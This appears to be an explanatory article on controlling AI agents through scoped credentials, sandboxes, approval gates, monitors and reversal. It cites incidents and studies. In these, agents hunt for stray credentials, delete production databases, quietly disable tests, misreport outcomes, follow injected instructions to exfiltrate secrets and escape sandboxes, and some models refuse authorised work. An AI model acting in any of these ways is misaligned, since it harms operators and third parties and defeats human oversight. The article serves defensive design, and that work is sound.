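# Limiting what AI agents can do in high-consequence settings: permissions, staging, monitoring, reversal and appeal

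## What agents can do and why their actions are limited

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools, with limited human direction at each step. A chatbot can draft a shop's letter about a refund, but a person still has to send it and pay the customer. An agent with access to the shop's email and payment accounts can do both. This saves work, but an agent that misreads a message can also make a wrong payment before anyone has checked it.

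An agent's operator, the organisation that deploys it and is accountable for it, can keep such errors small by granting few permissions at first and adding more in stages, requiring approval for risky actions, monitoring the agent as it runs, and keeping the means to undo what it did. The operator can also give people affected by an action a way to have it corrected.

### From text to action

At each step, the refund agent's model works from a context, which contains the operator's instructions, the customer's message and the results of earlier steps. The model is usually a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce more text. It produces a tool call, which is one request to a program or service, such as "refund $60 on this order". Ordinary software sends the request to the payment service with a credential, a key, password or token that proves its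 holder may act. Every credential has a scope, the list of actions and resources it covers. If the scope includes refunds, the payment service issues the refund. The software then adds the result to the context, and the model produces the next call.

The payment service checks only the credential. It cannot check whether the shop owes this customer $60 or whether the model interpreted the complaint correctly, so the credential's scope limits what an agent can do when it makes a mistake. Engineers use the term "blast radius" for everything that one faulty agent or misused credential could damage.

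A second weakness is that instructions and data both reach the model as text in its context. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, and the model may obey them as if they came from its user. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which five other security agencies co-wrote, gives the example of a phishing email that gets an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

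Much of what agents do is harmless or easy to repair. In a high-consequence setting, the possible harm is large, it is hard to undo, and it falls on people who did not choose the agent. A payroll agent at a large employer meets all three conditions, while a coding agent that edits a private project with a full version history meets none. Anthropic makes a similar distinction in Claude Code, its agent for programmers. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the program that screens tool calls is meant to block those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment.

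AI agents have already harmed an organization that had not chosen to use them. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing before release attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) traced the attack to a hacking challenge that OpenAI had set its models.

### Four causes, one place to intervene

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. Several of the examples come from the company's incident log.

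- **Overeager help.** The agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would allow. One agent met a login error partway through a task and, without asking, began searching the computer's settings for other credentials that might work.
- **Honest mistake.** The agent misjudges the blast radius. A user on a shared computing cluster said "cancel my job"; the agent picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it, though it might have belonged to someone else.
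- **Prompt injection.** A file contains a line telling the reader to send the project's passwords to a web address "for validation", and the agent sends them.
- **A misaligned model.** The agent pursues a goal of its own. An everyday version would be a coding agent that switches off a failing test and hides the fact, because its real aim has become a passing score.

Anthropic added that it was not seeing the fourth cause in practice at the time, but other records make that claim harder to maintain. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from a group that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention, and 25 of them combined overreach with some form of deception. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes agents that reasoned that they should not disable tests and then quietly disabled them. An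 outside observer can seldom tell whether such an agent had a goal of its own or just pushed too hard to finish the task.

The operator does not have to settle that question to limit damage. Anthropic's engineers give the same defence for all four causes, which is to block the action. A rule against sending passwords to outside addresses works on the tool call, which looks the same whether the model was careless, deceived or scheming. Instructions are weaker because they depend on the model, which may be what has gone wrong. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, told 22 models not to cheat on cybersecurity tasks, and the strictest wording cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%.

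People disagree about what should count as a limit outside the model. Anthropic's screening program is an AI model, separate from the one that acts, and it lets some dangerous actions through. The programmer Simon Willison objected in March 2026 that such protections are non-deterministic, and said he would rather have a robust sandbox, an isolated computing environment that restricts files and network connections by fixed rules. Fixed rules are more predictable, but they also have gaps. For example, a fraudulent invoice may fall within the payments an agent has permission to make. Sandboxes can also fail. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) recounts that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had first escaped from one.

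### How often agents misbehave

How often agents cheat depends heavily on the model. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the testing company put online in December 2026, covers 20 models on reward hacking, or cheating to complete an ordinary task. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026) reports further scores of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

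The small differences near the top deserve little weight, because Gray Swan ran each variant five times and Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. That uncertainty is far too small to explain the gap between the best and worst models. Cheating can also do damage. In one scenario, an agent that had to free space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

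A model that rarely cheats may still fail in other ways. Eastmoney reports that in Gray Swan's separate test of prompt injection, attacks succeeded least often against two Google models, Gemini 4 Argon (2.3%) and Gemini 4 Carbon (2.5%), followed by the Claude models, while attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded in 94.3% of cases. Users' complaints are also mostly about faults other than cheating. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 incident reports from public posts. An AI classifier labelled 43.4% of them as overeagerness, 17.2% as destructive actions and only 6.0% as reward hacking, with some reports under several labels. Nobody has verified the reports, so they indicate what people notice and complain about but are weak evidence of how often it happens.

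Zhang examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of evading monitoring in about 2% of them and of overstating success in about 2%. Such figures tend to be underestimates. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats the cheating rates it measures as lower bounds because the AI monitor that reads the transcripts may miss some instances. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

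### A simple model of expected loss

If nobody can bring the rate of harmful actions to zero, the operator has to ask what each one will cost. A rough formula separates the parts of that question:

**expected loss = N × p × (1 − c) × L × (1 − r)**

Here N is the number of actions the agent takes, p is the chance that any one of them is harmful, and c is the share of harmful actions that a person or program stops in time. L is the average loss from a harmful action that is not stopped in time, and r is the share of that loss that the operator can later undo.

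Suppose an agent makes 10,000 tool calls in a month and one in 1,000 is harmful, for a total of ten. If checks stop 80% of the harmful calls, two get through. At $5,000 each, they cost $10,000, and if the operator can undo 90% of that loss, $1,000 remains. Without checks or any way to undo the losses, the ten harmful calls would cost $50,000 a month.

Because the terms multiply, an operator can offset weakness in one with strength in another. Raising c from 0.8 to 0.9 halves the loss, and so does using a model that errs half as often. The loss also grows with the number of actions. An agent that errs once in a million actions still produces ten harmful ones if it takes ten million.

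| Control | Factor | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| A better-behaved model | p | Fewer harmful tool calls arise in the first place |
| Narrow permissions | L and c | Less lies within reach, and systems refuse calls outside the scope |
| Staged rollout | N and L | The agent takes few actions, with small stakes, while the operator learns what p is |
| Approval gate | c | A risky action waits until a person or separate program allows it |
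| Monitoring | c and r | Staff or software halt a bad run midway, or find damage while they can still repair it |
| Means of reversal | r | The operator restores the earlier state, or offsets the harm with a later action such as a refund |
| Fallback controller for physical equipment | c and L | A simple, well-tested controller takes over when the AI leaves set safety limits |
| Appeal path | r | A human with the power to do so corrects harm that an affected person reports |

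The formula is useful for comparing controls but poor at predicting disasters, because an average can hide a rare catastrophe. Ten losses of $5,000 total $50,000, which is also the average loss from a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $50 million. Most companies could absorb the ten small losses, but losing $50 million might end the business. Reward Hacking in the Wild collected reports of incidents, of which 78.8% did no damage or caused a loss that users could recover, and 3.4% were severe, which the paper defines as irreversible or critical harm. In a high-consequence setting, the few severe incidents may account for most of the loss.

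The factors also depend on one another. One credential may give access to both the data and its backups, as in the deletion at the software company PocketOS, and then r falls sharply just when L is highest. Suppose nine harmful actions in ten cost $500 each and the operator can undo them completely, while the tenth costs $45,500 and destroys the backups too. The average loss is still $5,000, and the operator still recovers from nine incidents in ten. With two harmful actions getting through, putting r = 0.9 into the formula again gives an expected loss of $1,000, but the true figure is $9,100. The formula needs r to be the share of dollar losses recovered, and a log of past recoveries can lead operators to use the share of incidents instead.

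A single action by an agent can also leave staff unable to stop harm or repair it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors describe an agent that installs security patches and has broad write access. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, and staff lose the records they would need to detect and trace an intrusion.

Harmful actions may also come in clusters. If they were independent, an agent that lets two through in an average month would let five or more through about one month in twenty. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gives reason to expect such months more often where agents see each other's work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested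 by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI has also warned that more capable models could do more harm even if they cheated no more often, which would raise L in the formula and leave p unchanged.

### The joint guidance of May 2026

Six government agencies have taken a position consistent with this calculation, though they do not express it in numbers. They are the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The New Zealand centre (NCSC-NZ) published their guidance on 1 May 2026. It mainly covers agents that run on large language models and is written for governments, industry and operators of critical infrastructure.

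The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors sort the risks into five categories:

- **Privilege:** an agent holds more access than its task needs, so whoever takes control of it inherits that access.
- **Design and configuration:** the set-up is insecure, for instance because a system checks permissions once at start-up and never again.
- **Behaviour:** the agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended. An agent whose task is to keep a system running might disable security updates to avoid restarts.
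- **Structural:** agents and tools depend on each other, and one fault spreads through all of them.
- **Accountability:** a decision passes through so many agents and scattered logs that nobody can establish what caused an error.

The agencies advise that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, should never give them broad or unrestricted access, and should consider whether it would be better to use a simpler solution or drop a low-value process. Until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, the agencies want operators to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to prioritise resilience, reversibility and containment of risk over efficiency gains. In terms of the formula, they do not trust anyone's estimate of p, so they want operators to work on c, L and r.

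An agent confined to low-risk tasks saves less labour than one with unrestricted access to the company's systems, and some operators have evidently decided against confining their agents this way. The agencies themselves observe that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, where they support mission-critical work.

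## Why broad credentials are a warning sign

A week before the six agencies published their advice, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings, payments and customer records. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. It was able to because it found a credential with far more permissions than the credential's purpose required.

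### The PocketOS deletion

About 30 hours after the incident, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described it in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent came with the AI code editor Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, where developers test changes away from the live system, when it hit a credential mismatch. Without asking, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a block of storage at the hosting company Railway.

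The agent searched for a token that would let it do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also worked for every other operation in Railway's programming interface, including deleting volumes. The agent sent one request, and Railway's servers deleted the volume in nine seconds with no confirmation step. The volume held the live production database, and Railway kept the volume's backups inside the same volume.

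Written rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands. When Crane asked for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This reply is weak evidence of the cause, because a model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. Anthropic had warned before release that the model could be "overly agentic" and take risky actions without permission, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw*.

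Crane complained that every Railway token was "effectively root", able to do anything. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replied for Railway that narrower tokens existed and that this one had the widest of four levels of access, but conceded that the choice was not obvious when creating a token. Both may be right. The narrower tokens work only in one workspace, project or environment, so a token confined to staging should not have worked on production. But Abdelwahab describes no limit on the kinds of operation an ordinary token can perform, so a token for managing the live site's domains could apparently still have deleted the site's data.

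Accounts of the recovery differ because Crane published during the outage, when the newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. People were arriving that Saturday to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild them from payment histories, calendars and emails. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) still gave the three-month-old backup as the outcome on 4 May. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-written entry in an incident monitor, lists "significant data loss".

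Better evidence points to a full recovery. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces a 27 April message in which Crane said Railway had recovered the data, and Abdelwahab wrote that the customer was back "with all their data". Railway also kept disaster backups at another site. Crane did not say in the message how complete the recovery was, so the claim that all the data was recovered rests on Railway's account.

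The deletion happened on Friday 24 April 2026. Crane said it came one day after a Railway announcement of 23 April, and the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page gives the same date.

PocketOS was fortunate. When another customer lost a volume on 13 April, a Railway employee replied in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that deletion through this interface was immediate and permanent. On 1 May, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026) announced a 48-hour delay before such deletions become final.

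### Similar cases, and how many there are

In July 2025 an agent on Replit, a platform for building software, deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the system. The reference list of *SNARE* (2026) puts the loss at 1,206 records on executives and more than 1,196 on companies. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but the platform's rollback then restored the data (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026, *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*). Replit's chief executive called the deletion "unacceptable" (Ticong, 2026, *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’*). The agent was building Lemkin's application and could already reach its live data, and these accounts don't mention a stray token.

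Kaya and colleagues add a third case, from February 2026, in which a coding agent deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club and its automated snapshots. Amazon's support staff restored the database a day later from an internal copy. In all three cases, the agent's instructions failed to stop it, and the data survived somewhere the agent could not reach. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reports that in July 2026 an agent running on Claude Opus 5 destroyed a production database it had mistaken for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data.

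Several research groups count such incidents, but they count different things:

- Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, catalogued 487 public disclosures, of which 92 were failures with no attacker involved. Real harm followed in 87 of those 92.
- Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, and classed 158 as incidents with confirmed harm. Where the reports showed whether recovery was possible, 40% of the harm was unrecoverable.
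- The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organisation, has the broadest count. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, describe its method of finding cases through public sources. Chandler gives its total as 698 between October 2025 and March 2026, covering any covert, deceptive or unrequested action by an AI agent or bot.

The centre's count has since grown quickly. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) reports over 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly double June's total, and Eastern Eye (2026) reports more than 1,600 for the year. The centre relies on people, mostly software developers, posting about incidents on X, so it misses incidents that nobody notices or posts about. Part of the growth may come from wider use of agents.

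None of these totals is a failure rate, because nobody knows how many agents ran without incident. Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells agent-security products, state this limit explicitly. Their registry also lists the access each agent's tools had as "unknown" in all 487 records. The case against broad credentials therefore has to be based mainly on how the harm happens, with some support from experiments.

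### Why breadth matters

An agent can do only what the credentials within its reach allow, whatever causes it to go wrong. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) points out that nobody can misuse a credential the operator never supplied, and that this will stay true as agents grow more capable. But an agent may also find credentials that nobody gave it for the task. The agent at PocketOS did its damage with such a token, and Anthropic's incident log records a similar search for spare credentials.

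Kaya and colleagues measured how often models use a credential they find. They gave small open-weight models database tasks with narrow permissions, and planted the credential of a superuser, an account with unlimited rights, in one of the tables. The models saw the credential in 106 of 4,032 trials and used it in 24 of those 106, mostly after the database had refused one of their requests. Larger models may behave differently, but an operator who wants to know how much damage an agent could do has to count every credential the agent could find.

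The operator also cannot assume that an agent with broad access will use only the part it needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios. Six of the agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) describes a benchmark on which models made this kind of choice more often after a temporary failure.

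Broad permissions also suggest that whoever granted them was in a hurry and took the default, because working out what a task needs usually produces a short list. According to Abdelwahab, the easiest way to create a token at Railway gave it more permissions than the task needed. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites one vendor's analysis in which accounts across several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated jobs on a code-hosting platform) to be over-privileged. Some of the unused access may have been granted deliberately for emergencies, but people probably did not choose most of it.

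A broad credential may also cover the backups that an operator needs after a mistake, as it did at PocketOS, and agents may not recognise that a backup should be kept. Kaya and colleagues recorded a permanent loss in 392 trials with default settings, and in 215 of these the agent had destroyed only a backup copy of a table. One task was to remove everything not on a list, and the list left out the copy. Logs are vulnerable in the same way, as in the agencies' example of the patching agent.

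Even intact logs can be misleading. Because the token was valid, Railway's servers handled the PocketOS request as they would have handled one from an ordinary deployment script, and in a log the request looks like an authorised customer deleting a volume.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers call one version of this problem the "confused deputy". The deputy is a program that acts for others with its own authority, and it is confused when someone gets it to do something they have no right to do themselves.

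The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors illustrate the risk of broad credentials with a procurement agent. An organisation wants the agent to approve purchases and write to suppliers. To avoid friction, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only at launch. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses and sends carefully crafted requests through it.

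The attacker is not authorized to approve payments, but the procurement agent is. When the agent submits the attacker's request, the payment system checks the agent's credential, finds it valid and pays. No step checks whether the person behind the request had the right to make it. The log shows a payment approved by the procurement agent, just as it would for a legitimate payment, so the fraud may go unnoticed for some time.

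Prompt injection can confuse an agent in the same way, and a narrower credential is only a partial remedy. Kaya and colleagues hid an instruction in a customer-support note that the agent had to summarise. They then restricted the agents as the database vendors advise, which on most systems meant that the agents could delete rows but not drop whole tables. On four of the database systems, the restrictions barely changed the loss of original rows. Between a third and a little over half of that loss came from deletions that the hidden instruction had requested. The restrictions did mostly prevent the agents from dropping the backup copy.

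### Six signs to look for

An operator can check for these signs before an agent starts work. All but the one about backups draw on advice from the Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors.

| Warning sign | Reason for concern |
|---|---|
| A token that stays valid for months or years | Anyone who finds or steals it can use it long after the original task is over |
| One token shared between several agents | A thief can pose as any of them, the logs cannot show which one acted, and revoking the token stops them all |
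| Access to production and backups together | A single call can destroy the data and the means of restoring it |
| Rights checked only at start-up | An old permission stays in force after the task has changed or an attacker has taken over a tool |
| An agent that can change its own rights | Its present scope puts no limit on the harm, because it can give itself more |
| No named owner | Nobody has the job of justifying the access, narrowing it or withdrawing it |

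Long-lived secrets are dangerous even when no agent misbehaves. In October 2026, attackers broke into the cloud hosting firm Railway and decrypted stored customer variables from at most 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000, according to *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026). TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000* reports that these variables included keys to paid AI services. The thieves ran up roughly $740,000 in unauthorised use, which they could not have done with expired keys.

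An agent that can grant access rights is a risk even when it is trying to follow instructions. At Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude chose a role with full administrative control over the cloud account, and the company's screening program blocked the attempt.

### How common broad grants are

The best figures on agents come from Anthropic's data on Claude Code settings in June 2026. At that time, Claude Code asked the user by default before running a shell command, which is a typed instruction to the operating system. Users could create allow-rules to let certain kinds of shell commands run without asking, and 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created at least one.

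Many of these rules were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command, and that another 43% allowed any command to a programming-language interpreter such as Python. The second kind is hardly narrower, since a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with a rule. If they cover all users, nearly half had let the agent do almost anything. If they cover only those with a rule, about a quarter of all users had.

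Other users had switched the checks off. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Approval fatigue is part of the reason.

On a developer's own computer, an allow-rule can have much the same effect as a credential, because coding agents there usually run with the user's own privileges and can read whatever tokens the user has left in files. Zhong and colleagues found harm outside the project folder in 42% of the cases they analysed for impact. The Claude Code figures have limits. They cover one product, Anthropic published them while arguing for an automated alternative to manual approval, and some of the bypassed sessions may have run in sandboxes with nothing valuable inside. They also predate August 2026, when Anthropic began making that alternative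 the default. That alternative suspends the broadest allow-rules while it is on.

### Flexibility and its price

People often have a good reason to grant broad access. An agent is useful because it can work out how to reach a goal, and nobody can list in advance every file and service it will need. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) accepts that this makes least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the access its task needs, harder to achieve for agents than for ordinary software. It recommends judging any least-privilege scheme by the legitimate requests it denies and the burden it puts on users, as well as by the attacks it prevents.

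Restricting agents can also hinder legitimate work. Zhong and colleagues found reports of sandboxes that blocked test suites, project builds and access to graphics processors. The agent software then offered to rerun the failed command outside the sandbox, and repeated offers pushed users to turn the sandbox off altogether. *SkillScope* (2026) found that simply deleting excess powers from agents' add-on skills made them substantially less useful for legitimate tasks.

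A refusal can lead an agent to look for and use a more powerful credential. The PocketOS agent began its search after a credential failed, and most of the models that used the planted superuser credential had first been refused. Narrowing an agent's own token may therefore help very little if the operator leaves a powerful one in a nearby file.

These findings count against badly fitted limits more than against limits in general. *SkillScope* also tested a method that let the agent use the excess powers only when the current task required them. This reduced the number of over-privileged skills from 95 to 13 and disrupted legitimate tasks less than deleting the powers outright. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* argues that software can work out a separate set of permissions for each task, because an agent's task arrives as text. That is feasible,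 but an automatic estimate can be too narrow or too broad. Broad permissions may well be sensible for exploratory work on disposable data, but they are much harder to defend where a mistake would stop other people's businesses for a weekend.

### What a warning sign can and cannot show

Most over-privileged programs never cause a disaster, so a broad credential does not prove that harm will follow. The label also predicts little when it applies to almost every program. If 99.8% of GitHub workflows are over-privileged, learning that a particular workflow is over-privileged can raise its estimated chance of causing harm by a factor of at most 1/0.998, or about 1.002, even if every harmful workflow is over-privileged.

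The breadth of a credential indicates how bad a failure could be, but the specific permissions matter more than the label "over-privileged." That label applies both to a workflow that can read a few unnecessary files and to a token that can delete a company's database. The absence of warning signs doesn't guarantee safety either, since the row deletions happened under vendor-recommended permissions.

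Broad credentials call for an explanation, and sometimes there is a good one. An agent that restores databases after a failure needs access to both production and backups. Its operator can explain that need, name the person responsible for the token, and keep another copy of the backups where the agent cannot access it. The PocketOS token had no such justification, because adding a web domain never requires permission to delete a database.

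## Narrowing permissions and keeping credentials out of reach

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out least privilege, the rule that PocketOS's token violated, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They also called for complete mediation, which means checking every access rather than checking only once at start-up.

Least privilege is easier to apply to a payroll script, which makes the same calls every month, than to an agent. The agent's calls are not fixed when the work begins, and an email it reads halfway through may change them. Many operators respond by granting every permission the agent might need. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) instead recommends that developers should tie permissions to the current task rather than to the agent's lasting identity, and that any extra access should need explicit authorisation.

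Something then has to decide what the agent may do as it works. The model knows the most about the task, but an attacker's text can redirect it. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Halil Burak Noyan contrasts agents with capability systems, a 1960s design in which a program holds a separate, unforgeable ticket for each thing it may do. Those systems trusted the program to protect its tickets and to restrict what they allowed before passing them on. An agent under prompt injection might hand over all its tickets, so something outside the model has to make the decision.

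### When the model decides

*SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading models on this decision, and they did badly. The benchmark has 135 pairs of scenarios set in a fictional consulting firm. Both scenarios in a pair contain the same request, but the agent should carry it out in one and refuse it in the other. In one pair, a memo asks the agent to forward a client's contact list. The memo comes from a verified colleague in the first scenario and from an outsider whose identity the system could not confirm in the second. A model passes a pair only if it gets both scenarios right, so a model that always obeys or always refuses scores zero.

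At first the models were not told who wrote a document or what the user was entitled to do. None of the four open-source agent systems that the researchers audited gives the model a list of the user's permissions either. Without this information, the two halves of each pair looked identical to the models, which carried out both requests in 55% of pairs. The pass rate was 5.8%, all of it due to chance variation. When the researchers labelled each document with its author and listed the user's permissions, the pass rate rose to 49%. They calculate that a program blocking every unauthorised call would raise it to 63%.

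The other 37% are failures to do authorised work, which no outside check can fix. Models often declined because the material looked sensitive, even though the user had a right to it. Some of these failures occurred because the test stopped after five turns, but excluding them raises the completion rate for authorised requests only to about 67%.

The calculation also assumes that the program has more information than most real ones would. A program can look up whether a user may open a file, but to detect that a request came from a document, it has to track which text caused the call, and the audited systems do not. Labels help the model with such cases, but attackers can imitate them. In 25 of 300 runs, models followed a false label or permission that the researchers had planted in a document.

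### One request from start to finish

Suppose a doctor at a hospital's Eastside clinic falls ill, and a clerk asks the hospital's scheduling agent to move the doctor's 18 Tuesday appointments. A well-built system handles the request in five steps.

1. The agent proves which program it is, using an identity of its own. The logs can then distinguish its changes from the clerk's, and staff can suspend the agent without locking the clerk out.
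2. The clerk's login shows who is delegating the task. A token service records that this agent is acting for this clerk.
3. The service issues a token that names one clinic and two permitted actions, reading the schedule and moving an appointment. The token allows at most 20 changes and expires after ten minutes.
4. At every call, a program outside the model compares the request with the token. Moving an Eastside appointment passes. Cancelling one fails, even if a note in the schedule has persuaded the model that it should.
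5. When the task ends, or when someone notices a problem, the service revokes the token and every token derived from it.

The third step depends on a rule for combining different people's decisions about access:

**effective authority = what the user may do ∩ what the agent's role allows ∩ what the task needs**

The symbol ∩ means that only permissions on all three lists survive.

| | Clinics | Actions |
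|---|---|---|
| The clerk may | Eastside, Northgate | Read, book, move, cancel |
| The agent's role allows | All twelve | Read, move, cancel |
| The task needs | Eastside | Read, move |
| The token grants | Eastside | Read, move |

In this example the result is the same as the task's needs. The other two lists matter when the estimate of those needs includes something it shouldn't. If the program that estimates them mistakenly adds "edit patient records", the agent still doesn't get that permission, because it is on neither of the other lists. Without the user's list, the clerk could carry out a confused-deputy attack by asking the agent to do something she has no right to do herself. Without the role's list, an agent working for the hospital's director could inherit any of the director's powers that a badly worded task seemed to need.

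Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) leaves open whether an agent should have its own identity or act as an extension of its user, and suggests the answer may be a blend. The rule above is one way to combine the two.

The agent may pass part of the job to a sub-agent, but only with a subset of its own authority. A sub-agent that looks for free slots needs to read Eastside's schedule and nothing else. The token service has to keep one count of changes for the whole task. Otherwise, the scheduling agent could give its allowance of 20 changes to each of three sub-agents, and together they could make 60 while each stayed within its limit. The service also has to refuse automatic renewals, or the agent could collect another 20 changes every ten minutes.

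Revoking an agent's authority may not stop actions that were already approved and are waiting in a queue. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, describes a trading agent whose order is approved and waiting when a change in conditions reduces the agent's trading limit. If the program that empties the queue treats the approval as final, the order goes out under authority that the agent no longer has. Shajari proposes numbering each version of the agent's authority and rejecting any order with an old number at the moment it would take effect. This method has so far run only against a simulated broker.

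A hijacked agent with the hospital's token can read one clinic's schedule and move 20 appointments to the wrong times, which is still serious for a patient who needed to be seen on Wednesday. If the agent had a credential for the whole scheduling system, it could cancel every appointment in twelve clinics.

### Limits on the contents of a call

Permission to use a tool does not define what an agent may do with it. OAuth, a widely used standard for letting a program act on a user's behalf, grants permissions called scopes, such as "send email". *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that such a scope does not specify the recipient or the purpose. An agent with the "send email" scope can therefore send anything to anyone.

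A better check also covers the arguments, the values the agent fills in when it makes a call. For the shop's refund agent, the rules might require that a refund not exceed what the customer paid, go only to the card used for the purchase, and apply to the order in the complaint. A customer could still talk the agent into an undeserved $60 refund, but a hidden instruction could not get it to send $5,000 to a stranger. An extension to OAuth called Rich Authorization Requests lets a token carry details like these for a single transaction. The operator can also limit the data a call returns, for instance by removing diagnoses from the clinic's schedule before the model reads it.

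Reading a confidential file and sending an email may each be fine, but an agent that does one after the other can leak the file. Noyan tested rules against risky pairs of permissions, such as reading a database and making web requests, by removing one permission of each pair before work began. When the rules applied to every permission a department's agents might hold, they blocked between 6% and 31% of legitimate tasks in three departments. Nearly all the blocked tasks needed only one permission of the pair. Blocking an agent only when it tries to use the second permission should avoid this problem, though Noyan did not test it.

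Engineers also have to choose where to check an agent's permissions. A check beside the model can take account of the task, but an agent can bypass it by finding another route to the service. A check at the service is much harder to bypass, but a valid token may be the only information it has. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends using several checks together, which is sensible but means more rules to maintain.

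### Keeping the credential away from the agent

An agent can leak any credential it can read. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher ran a phishing exercise in which an employee started Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine work. One step in the prompt told the agent to send the computer's cloud credentials to an outside address. Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials 24 times. The instruction came from the user, so the model's defences against injected text had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and network connections work in this situation.

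The most direct protection is to keep credentials outside the sandbox where the agent works. The agent sends a request without a password or key. A proxy, a program that relays network traffic, checks the request, adds the credential if the rules permit it, and forwards the request to the service. The agent gets the result without holding the key, so it cannot print the key in a log or give it to an attacker. If the agent searches the sandbox for a stronger credential after an error, as the PocketOS agent did, it will not find one.

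This works only if the sandbox is tight. *Permission Denied* (2026), which measures how restrictions affect the success and cost of coding agents, groups them by which network addresses a program can contact, which files it can reach, and how much power it has over the operating system. An operator can leave each of these open, restrict it or lock it. The operating system enforces the limits on every process, regardless of the model's output.

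Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, runs code inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system and files. The machine can reach a folder that the user selects, and its access can be read-only, full, or without permission to delete. The user's credentials stay in the real computer's password store. The virtual machine gets a weaker token that lasts for one session, and revoking it leaves the user's own login intact.

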